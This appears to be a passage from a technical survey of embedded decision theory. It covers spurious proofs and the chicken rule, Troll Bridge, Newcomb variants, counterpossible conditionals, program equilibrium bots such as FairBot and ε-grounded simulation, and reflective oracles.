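The post describes this as a precise notion of the best action relative to S. If S proves that some action is best, the agent takes it. But when the players in a game have different programs or payoffs, S often fails to prove a payoff for some actions, and the agent gives up in step 2. A reader suggested counting those actions as worth zero. Slepnev agreed that this rule would work but was reluctant to call the result optimal.

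### Without the oracle

No program can do what the oracle does, so a real agent needs a version of the chicken rule with a limited search. One such agent first collects proofs about its payoffs, the longest of which has length L. It then spends 10ᴸ more steps looking for a proof that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. Suppose the first search produced a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. That proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, which includes the text of U, so 10ᴸ steps are enough to find the natural proof too. Together, the two proofs show that the agent doesn't take the $10, so the chicken rule makes the agent take it. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so the first search can't have produced the spurious proof.

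This argument works for simple cases like the $5-and-$10 problem, but it has to be checked for each world program. A long enough calculation inside U could make the natural proof too long to find in time. The result can also depend on the order in which the agent examines proofs, and Slepnev knew of no good way to reason formally about that order.

Garrabrant also points out that a limited search may prove a complicated statement but miss a simple consequence of it, whereas the oracle detects everything that S proves. For example, the search might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5". The chicken rule would then not apply, and the longer statement could still support a spurious proof.

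### An agent that can work out the prediction

The philosopher Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which more computing power seems to hurt the agent. The agent can work out what the predictor did, so it treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two formal versions of Newcomb's problem, in which one party has stronger axioms and the other can search longer for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down to $0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take one box.

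| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to length N | one box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to length N | All proofs in PA | both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent can prove in ZFC that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, it does, because PA is sound. Conversely, if the agent takes one box, PA proves it, because the agent's search is limited and its whole run can be written out as a proof in PA. The agent therefore proves that if it takes one box, the predictor will fill that box. It can't also prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it did, it would take both and get $1,000, and ZFC would prove that too, which would make ZFC inconsistent.

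In the second version, the predictor's search is limited, so a proof in PA can include every step of the predictor's run and show what is in the box. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both pays $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing, so the agent again takes both. The predictor can prove in a few lines of ZFC that the agent takes both either way, so it leaves the box empty.

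The chicken rule doesn't help in the second version. The contents of the box aren't enough for PA to prove which action the agent will take, so the rule never applies. The agent finds one payoff for each action and takes both boxes.

Lewis and Richardson argued that a predictor and a chooser can't both finish simulating each other. Here, the predictor succeeds with a much shorter search than the agent's, because a short proof can establish the result of a very long calculation.

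The agent is in the same position as someone who can see into both boxes. If it committed to taking only one box regardless of what it calculated, the predictor could prove this and would fill that box. But an agent that always acts on the best payoff it can prove cannot make this commitment.

A commenter on the post suggests that taking both boxes may be right here, because the agent's system, PA, can't prove that the predictor's system, ZFC, is consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, the predictor might make false predictions. Still, the commenter finds it worrying that PA proves "if I take one box, I get $0" but not "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". From outside, we can see that an agent that took one box would have found it full.

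### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule causes a different failure in Troll Bridge, a problem that *Troll Bridge* credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying on its side. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

We believe that PA is consistent, so crossing is safe. But an agent that uses PA and the chicken rule proves that crossing would destroy the bridge. Let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

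1. Suppose PA proves X, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that it won't, so that the chicken rule applies, or if PA proves that crossing pays 10.
3. In the second case, PA has proved that crossing pays both 10 and −10, so it also proves that the agent won't cross.
4. Either way, PA proves that the agent won't cross. PA can also verify that the chicken rule then makes the agent cross. So PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
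5. So if PA proves X, X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and stays where it is.

Staying is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But that should leave the agent unsure what would happen if it crossed the bridge, and instead it is certain that crossing would end in disaster. It also reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

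One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The reader argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, its logic would then be inconsistent, so it should not cross. The reply in the discussion was that a chess player should work out what a move leads to without first assuming that only a madman would play it. Otherwise, the player might reject a good move for looking mad, when their own refusal to play it is the only reason it looks that way.

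The mistake is clearer when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose the agent gives probability zero to anything that PA refutes. If it gives probability zero to crossing, it crosses. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero. A similar argument makes the agent certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

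This certainty doesn't depend on how bad the explosion is. If the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001 and had a 1% chance of happening, crossing would be worth about 9.9. The agent would still refuse, because it is certain that crossing would lose it 0.000001.

Experience doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent sometimes crosses at random, and the troll counts this as a bad reason. If the agent revises its probabilities as it finds proofs, it may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never deliberately cross again. An ordinary learning program that does no logical reasoning may also fail to cross if all its early attempts are random. But if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses, and nothing it experiences leads it to stop.

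*Troll Bridge* compares the agent to an EDT agent that refuses to smoke because smoking is evidence of a harmful gene. Each agent treats its action as evidence that something is wrong with itself. The post concludes that choosing by proof is closely related to EDT, since in both the agent adds the action to what it knows and works out what else must then be true.

Without the chicken rule, spurious proofs can mislead the agent even in a choice between $5 and $10, but with the rule, the agent fails at Troll Bridge. The $5-and-$10 failure seems more serious because it can happen by accident, without a troll.

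### What would follow from an impossible action?

The agent wants to know what would happen if it took the $10. The logical conditional doesn't provide this information, because it is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* traces the confusion between the two to the word "I" in "What would happen if I took this action?", which refers both to the real agent and to an imagined one that acts differently.

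One way to separate sensible conditionals from spurious ones is to compare proof lengths. Garrabrant conjectured that if "if P, then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P, then not Q", then Q would be true if P were. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges this with an early form of Troll Bridge. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other action yields 5. PA has a short proof that action 1 would yield 0, and the chicken rule ensures that PA has no proof, however long, that it would yield anything else. The conjecture therefore implies that action 1 would yield 0, but it would actually yield 10 because PA is consistent.

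An agent could avoid Troll Bridge by using a separate account of what its actions would lead to. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls this the easy way out and describes such an agent as a CDT agent in a broad sense, whether the account is based on physical causes or something else. The agent can accept the proof of "if I cross, I get −10" and still judge that it would get 10 by crossing, but it needs some way to arrive at the separate account.

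A counterpossible is a conditional about something impossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that an ideal decision procedure would need a theory of counterpossibles, and found neither of their two attempts satisfactory. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT's defenders acknowledge, in both main papers on FDT, that they have no full or satisfactory account.

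In the standard theory of Stalnaker and Lewis, every counterpossible is true. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, give the example of Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. The standard theory makes both true, just as a conditional in PA is true whatever payoff it assigns to the bill the agent leaves behind.

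Some philosophers add impossible worlds, in which impossible things happen. If logic fails in all of them, we can no longer reason about them. Huang and Wen therefore divide them into two groups. In one, the laws of logic hold but some deeper fact about the world is different, such as gold having atomic number 50. In the other, logic itself fails, and a statement and its denial can both be true. We can then use ordinary logic to work out what would follow if gold had atomic number 50.

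Their logic evaluates "if P, then Q" using a selection function, which picks the worlds to consider when P is true. The conditional is true if Q holds in all of them. If the function picks no worlds, the conditional is automatically true, so a second version of the logic requires it to pick at least one. "If A took the $10, it would get nothing" can then be false. But the logic allows both a function that picks worlds where the agent gets $10 and one that picks worlds where it gets nothing, so an agent would still need a reason to use the first.

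*Operationalizing FDT* tries to supply such a reason by drawing a causal graph of logical facts. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an arrow leads from "my algorithm pays" to "the driver predicts that I pay", and another leads from that prediction to "I am in town". To imagine refusing to pay, the traveller changes the first fact and forgets everything that depends on it, including being in town. An agent reasoning about physical causes doesn't usually have to forget anything, because the effects of its action lie in the future and it hasn't seen them yet.

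It is hard to determine which arrows the graph should have. The post suggests using patterns of dependence, as statisticians do with physical causes. For example, knowing one fact may help predict another until we learn a third that explains both. But an agent that is already certain of all three facts has no dependence left to measure. It would have to return to an earlier state in which it hadn't yet worked them out. One proposal is to use the earlier probabilities of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time. Another is to measure how much the arguments for two facts have in common. The post doesn't develop either proposal into a full definition, and its own procedure still relies on intuition to draw the graph.

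## Two programs that read each other's code

Newcomb's predictor gains nothing by being right, but in a game both players have something at stake, and each may try to predict the other. If the players are programs that receive each other's source code, each program's input describes an agent whose behaviour depends on that program.

### Matching Pennies

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses Matching Pennies to show what goes wrong. Two players, Even and Odd, each choose heads or tails. Even wins $1 if the choices match, and Odd wins $1 if they differ. Both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and quining lets each have the other's full source code.

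Suppose both programs predict correctly and play to win. If Even plays heads, Odd foresees this and plays tails. But Even foresees that and plays tails too, so Odd switches to heads, and so does Even. If 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails, Even's move e must equal Odd's move o, and o must equal 1 − e. Then e = 1 − e, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. This is the same contradiction the contrary agent produces, except that it now arises from two programs together.

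If Even runs Odd's code to learn its move, and Odd runs Even's, each run starts another. In practice, neither program ever moves, so they never reach a contradiction.

The economist Ken Binmore had described this difficulty in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), where he imagined Turing machines that exchange their code before a game begins. A universal machine can run any other machine, so a perfectly rational one should be able to predict its opponents. But Binmore argued that it can't "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game", and concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

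Under this argument, one program can still predict the other if it has enough steps to simulate the other to the end, as with Scriven's contrary chooser. Prediction fails when each program has to predict the other's move before making its own.

A halting oracle, which correctly reports whether any ordinary program will stop, helps only if just one player has it. Odd could learn Even's move without running anything by asking the oracle about a program that runs Even, stops if Even plays heads and otherwise loops forever. But if Even has the oracle too, Even is no longer an ordinary program, and the oracle doesn't answer questions about programs that consult it. A stronger oracle could answer questions about those programs, but not about programs that consult the stronger oracle, so giving it to both players recreates the problem. No oracle with definite answers can avoid this, because its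 answers would have to make both e = o and o = 1 − e true. Reflective oracles avoid it by answering some questions at random.

Classical game theory also relies on randomness. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only Nash equilibrium in Matching Pennies is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2.

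### A circle with two consistent answers

The prisoner's dilemma is more forgiving. In one version, each player either keeps $1 (defects) or gives the other player $3 (cooperates). Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses the resulting payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Defect | $4 | $1 |

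Defecting always pays $1 more, so in the ordinary game both players defect and get $1 each.

Suppose each player submits a program, and the two programs read each other and then choose. If each program does whatever the other does, both cooperating and both defecting are consistent outcomes. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) studied such mutually dependent programs by looking for fixed points. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so this approach doesn't determine what a program should do. The programs need a procedure that ends, preferably in cooperation.

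### Comparing texts

The simplest procedure doesn't predict anything. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has both players submit a program that compares the two source codes:

```
def copy_bot(other):
    return "cooperate" if other == my_source else "defect"
```

Two copies cooperate and earn $3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. McAfee had described the same program in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

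There is no regress because neither program runs the other. Tennenholtz's programming language has no loops at all, so every program in it stops.

Tennenholtz proves that in any game, programs using this method can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold them to by punishing them. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. In this prisoner's dilemma, the punishment level is $1, so one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for averages of $1.80 and $3.40. If the player who always cooperates submits a different program, the other program defects.

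But this arrangement fails if the programs differ by even one character. If one player types two spaces after `return`, the program does what it did before, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets $1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a comment has the same effect. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on game theory for AI systems, told Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that one player might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The method therefore assumes that the players agreed on an exact text, which is unlikely if they write their programs separately.

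Looser comparisons are easy to exploit. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Proving that the other program cooperates

Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

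Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though it seems they should get stuck because each has to work out what the other will do. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □X means that PA proves X.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so PA proves □A → B. Likewise, PA proves □B → A.
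2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, PA therefore proves that if □(A and B), then A and B.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The proof depends on what the programs do, not on their exact text, so the two FairBots can differ in spacing or even be in different programming languages.

FairBot is also safe. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot's opponent gets $3 by provably cooperating and at most $1 otherwise, so submitting another FairBot is a best reply. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives both the cooperation and its stability in the same way.

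The programs cooperate here only because each tries to prove that the other cooperates. Suppose instead that each program defects if it proves that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. The three steps still work with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so both programs defect. Either proof is self-fulfilling, so whether the programs reach the better outcome depends on which one the programmer has them look for.

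In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed a variant that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Against an exact copy, that statement has the form "if P, then P", so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem.

A real program has to limit its search for proofs, but Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem still applies. Two FairBots that check all proofs up to some length still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. The opponent's behaviour must also be provable, which is a harder condition to meet. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

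### Should a program exploit an unconditional cooperator?

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get $4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. They quote Binmore's view that rational players should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play.

Their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

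The second proof needs a stronger formal system. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because PA doesn't prove that the defector cooperates. But PA can't prove that it lacks such a proof, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore looks for the second proof in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise. A strategic opponent might sometimes submit one as bait, and at other times submit a tester that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. If the opponent submits the tester with probability t, a program that cooperates with both gets $3. A program that exploits unconditional cooperators gets $4 against the bait but only $1 against the tester, because both defect, for an average of $(4 − 3t). This is more than $3 only if t is less than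 1/3. Exploitation probably earns more against a careless programmer, but it may not against someone who has studied program equilibrium.

### Simulating with a chance of stopping

Running the opponent is a more obvious way to find out what it will do, but two programs that do this never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the regress by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking:

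```
def grounded_bot(other):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return run(other, my_source)
```

Oesterheld calls this program the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability. When two of them meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each run has probability ε of ending the chain. The chain contains exactly k simulations with probability (1 − ε)ᵏε, so the average number is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01. The last program returns "cooperate", and every program above it copies this answer, so both players always cooperate.

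Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. For the program, the earlier rounds are only simulated.

The chance of cooperating blindly must not be too high, or the opponent can profit by defecting. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. The grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The opponent receives $3 whenever the grounded program cooperates, and keeps $1 whenever it defects itself, so its average payoff is

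3[ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's average payoff rises with p, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns it $3. At exactly 2/3, p makes no difference to its average payoff, and above 2/3 it does best by always defecting. With ε = 0.8, for example, always defecting earns it $3.40 on average.

A small ε makes the program safer but slower. Against an unconditional defector, the grounded program loses an average of ε dollars compared with defecting. Setting ε to 0.01 reduces this loss to one cent, but two such programs then need about 99 nested simulations, even though the outcome is certain. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also names long run times as a weakness. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work.

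This method needs random numbers and an opponent that stops whenever the programs it runs stop. The method doesn't require understanding the opponent's code, so it could work with a neural network that nobody can prove anything about.

| Opponent | Exact-copy program | FairBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of itself | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Copy with an extra space | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
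| Always cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Always defects | defects | defects | defects with probability 1 − ε |

Oesterheld uses Löb's theorem again to prove that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded program does too, whether it copies FairBot or cooperates unconditionally. So if PA proves that the grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and so the grounded program does too. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the grounded program cooperates, and FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. PrudentBot needs a small adjustment, because the grounded program occasionally cooperates even with an unconditional defector. The exact-copy program defects against all of them.

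### Why these methods don't solve Matching Pennies

All three methods select one of the prisoner's dilemma's consistent answers, but Matching Pennies has no consistent answer. Suppose Even submits a deterministic program that always stops, whatever it reads. Odd can win by submitting a program that feeds its own source code to Even's program and returns the opposite move. Even can beat any such program of Odd's in the same way, by matching its move. So no pair of deterministic programs that always stop is an equilibrium, because whichever player is losing could win by switching programs.

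Comparing texts doesn't help here because one player can gain only at the other's expense. Their winnings always total $1, and each can guarantee an average of 50 cents by tossing a coin. By Tennenholtz's theorem, the only equilibrium payoff is therefore 50 cents each, which they can get without reading each other's code.

Proofs don't help either. Suppose Even matches any move it can prove Odd will make, Odd does the opposite of any move it can prove Even will make, and each plays a default move if it finds no proof. If Even found a proof, its search would be a finite calculation, so PA could also prove what Even does next. Odd would find that proof and play the opposite. If both proofs were correct, the two moves would have to both match and differ, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies if Odd finds a proof, so if PA is sound, neither program finds one and the default moves decide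 who wins. If the searches have limits, a program with a much longer limit than its opponent's can follow the opponent's entire failed search, predict its default move, and win.

ε-grounded simulation does produce moves. Suppose both programs play heads with probability ε, and otherwise run the other program and respond to its move. As the chain of simulations gets longer, Even's move runs heads, heads, tails, tails and then repeats. The length is random, so Even plays heads with probability 1/(1 + (1 − ε)²), which is about 50.5% for ε = 0.01. This is close to tossing a coin, but it isn't a prediction. The simulated opponent draws its own random numbers, so its move says nothing about the particular move the real opponent is about to make.

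### Which outcomes can simulation reach?

Another problem with Oesterheld's original method is that it may never finish when there are three players. A program that runs both opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, so simulations start faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues show that the chance of ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine when ε = 0.1.

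They solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, and counts how many come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.91, 0.04. Three numbers come before 0.04, so the program acts as though three rounds of a repeated game had already been played. To compute what happened in those rounds, it runs every program, including itself, on three shortened lists, which begin at 0.04, 0.91 and 0.35 respectively. A program whose list begins with 0.04 moves without running anything, so every chain of simulations ends there.

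The number of simulations still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and the average running time can be infinite even though the programs are certain to stop. But most of the simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store their results, the average running time is finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε, provided each program's rule for choosing a move is quick to compute.

If all the players receive the same list, they simulate the same repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can then sustain any outcome that gives every player more than their punishment level, which is essentially the same range of outcomes that comparing texts can sustain. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer reached a similar result in 2024 with a shared device that lets players watch a simulation of their own interaction. The simulated players usually have such a device too.

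Simulation can achieve less if each player has a separate list. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate takes 14 and leaves them nothing. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, they can enforce a fair split in which everyone gets 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number so far down the list that the others' simulations never remove it. The other two pirates' programs simulate it with their own lists, so each detects a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate therefore averages 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 14, or about 11.2 pieces, when he defects, and 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 10, or about 9.4, when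 he cooperates. His overall average is 10.75, which is better than the 10 he would get from cooperating. If the others punish him by defecting instead, he still averages about 10.66, which is also more than 10.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that rely only on simulation cannot make full cooperation stable here unless they use running forever as a threat. Programs that compare texts can, because they all detect a changed program with certainty and at the same time.

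This obstacle disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one from each player's action. The prisoner's dilemma above is such a game, since cooperating always gives the other player $3 and defecting always keeps $1. Punishments then add up, so the punishers don't have to act together, and separate lists are enough.

Players can sometimes do better by submitting different kinds of program from each other. Suppose Eve has $3 and can keep it or send it to Adam, which doubles it to $6. Adam can keep all $6 or return $4. If Eve's program simulates Adam's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, Adam can profit by being greedy occasionally. If he is greedy with probability g, he averages (1 − g)(2 + 4g), which reaches $2.25 at g = 1/4, compared with $2 for always being fair. If Eve's program simulates his twice and requires both results to be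 fair, he averages (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is never more than $2. Adam then does best with a program that is always fair. That program runs no other program, so Eve's can simulate it twice without risking a regress.

Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can reach without shared random numbers. Their results with shared random numbers require the players to agree on the source of those numbers and on the value of ε. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with slightly different values of ε still stop, but no longer correspond neatly to players in a repeated game. He also has mixed feelings about folk theorems, because they show that cooperation can be stable but show the same for outcomes in which a player gets barely more than they would under the others' worst punishment.

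## Reflective oracles

If both players in Matching Pennies consult the same oracle, its answers can't all be deterministic. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore designed an oracle that may answer borderline questions at random. Programs can query it about any program, including ones that consult the same oracle.

### What the oracle answers

Each question to the oracle is whether a program M returns 1 with probability greater than a fraction p. M may toss coins and consult the oracle. The answer, O(M, p), is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

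| Probability that M returns 1 | Value of O(M, p) |
|---|---|
| Above p | always 1 |
| Below p | always 0 |
| Exactly p | 1 or 0 at random, in any proportion |

An oracle is reflective if it follows this table for every program that is certain to stop and return 0 or 1. Each answer is a separate draw, so a program that asks the same borderline question twice may get two different answers.

A program can use these answers to measure a probability to any precision. It first queries the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, halving the range each time. Ten queries narrow the range to less than a thousandth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that this search never runs M, so it can't start a regress. But the program can never confirm that a probability is exactly p, because the oracle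 may give either answer when the two are equal.

The definition also covers programs that might run forever. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops, the oracle answers as though the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. For a program that never stops, that number can be anything from 0 to 1, so the oracle's answers don't reveal whether a program stops.

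### The liar machine

The contrary agent from the diagonal argument now becomes a program that asks the oracle about itself and returns the opposite:

```
def M():
    return 1 - O(M, 0.5)
```

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M then returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1, so 1 − q would be 0. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, so 1 − q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q = 1/2. As Wyeth and colleagues note, every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin toss. Its answers for nearby thresholds can still be deterministic. For example, if another program asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 0.49, the oracle always answers 1.

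The same argument works for other thresholds. If M queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.7, and M returns 1 with probability 0.3.

With a threshold of 0, the program M is `1 - O(M, 0)`, which returns 1 only if the oracle answers no when asked whether M has any chance of returning 1. This is a version of the chicken rule, under which an agent takes an action if it proves that it won't. If M had any chance of returning 1, the oracle would always answer yes and M would always return 0. So M never returns 1, and the oracle always answers yes even though the probability is exactly 0. The definition allows this answer because the probability equals the threshold. The chicken rule therefore never takes effect. The discussion of *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* includes a more general warning that asking whether a probability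 is exactly 0 can lead to liar paradoxes.

### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to be right about infinitely many programs at once, and many of them depend on its answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to functions that assign a set of points to each point. A fixed point of such a function is a point that belongs to the set assigned to it. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because it needs a continuous function, and the oracle's answer jumps from no to yes as a probability crosses p.

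The proof starts with two lists. The first gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the second gives the probability that each program returns 1. The lists may be wrong at first, so a rule specifies which new lists can replace them:

- The new probability of answering 1 to (M, p) is 1 if the old list puts M above p, and 0 if it puts M below p. If the old list puts M exactly at p, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
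- The new probability for M comes from following M for one step and looking up the program that remains. If M tosses a coin, it is the average for the two programs that might remain. If M consults the oracle, it is a similar average, weighted by the old probabilities of the two answers. If M stops, its output settles the matter.

A pair of lists that can replace itself gives a reflective oracle, because the answers and the programs' behaviour are consistent with each other.

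Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a pair if there is always at least one allowed replacement, any mixture of two allowed replacements is also allowed, and the limit of a sequence of allowed replacements is allowed too. The last two conditions explain why the oracle has to randomise. The answer is 1 just above p and 0 just below it, so the limit condition requires both answers to be allowed at p itself. The mixture condition then requires every probability in between to be allowed. If the oracle couldn't randomise, the theorem wouldn't apply, and the liar machine shows that no such oracle could exist.

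The proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, since there are infinitely many programs. In a comment on Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), Cole Wyeth pointed out that the step about limits needs a further technical condition, which holds because the programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Randomising also removes what Lawvere's version of the diagonal argument depends on, a function with no fixed point.

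This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle's answers, but for some finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues do so by turning the questions into a game and finding one of its Nash equilibria. The game for the liar machine has three players. The first answers the question about M and gets a payoff of 1/2 for saying no. For saying yes, the payoff is 1 if M returns 1 and 0 otherwise. The second player supplies the answer that M receives. The third plays a variant of Matching Pennies with the second, whose payoffs force the second to say yes with the same probability as the first.

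In equilibrium the first player gains nothing by favouring either answer, so M returns 1 half the time. The second player is necessary because M would otherwise receive the first player's own answer. Saying yes would then make M return 0 and give the first player a payoff of zero, so the first player would always say no. That answer would be wrong, because M would then always return 1.

### Choosing with one question

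An agent can use the oracle to maximise expected utility. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and a program W(a) that models what would happen if it took action a. Utilities u lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

[u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1] / 2,

and otherwise returns 0. If W involves chance, this probability is an average over what might happen. It is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent needs to ask only one question:

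```
def A():
    return O(E, 0.5)
```

For example, suppose action 0 pays $20, which the agent assigns a utility of 1, and action 1 pays $15, which it assigns 0.75. E then returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle answers 0, so the agent takes the $20. If the actions were equally good, either answer would be acceptable.

With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

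W can contain other agents that query the oracle about A, because A doesn't run W. A halts after its query, so other programs can also run it safely. A also handles the $5-and-$10 problem. If action 1 takes the $10, E returns 1 with probability 0.75 and A takes the $10. A doesn't have to prove anything about an action it won't take, because W already specifies the outcome of each action.

### Matching Pennies and Nash equilibria

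In Matching Pennies, Even wants the coins to match. Let e and o be the probabilities that Even and Odd play heads, which is action 1. Even wins with probability o by playing heads and 1 − o by playing tails. Even's program E therefore returns 1 with probability [o − (1 − o) + 1]/2 = o. The same calculation for Odd gives 1 − e.

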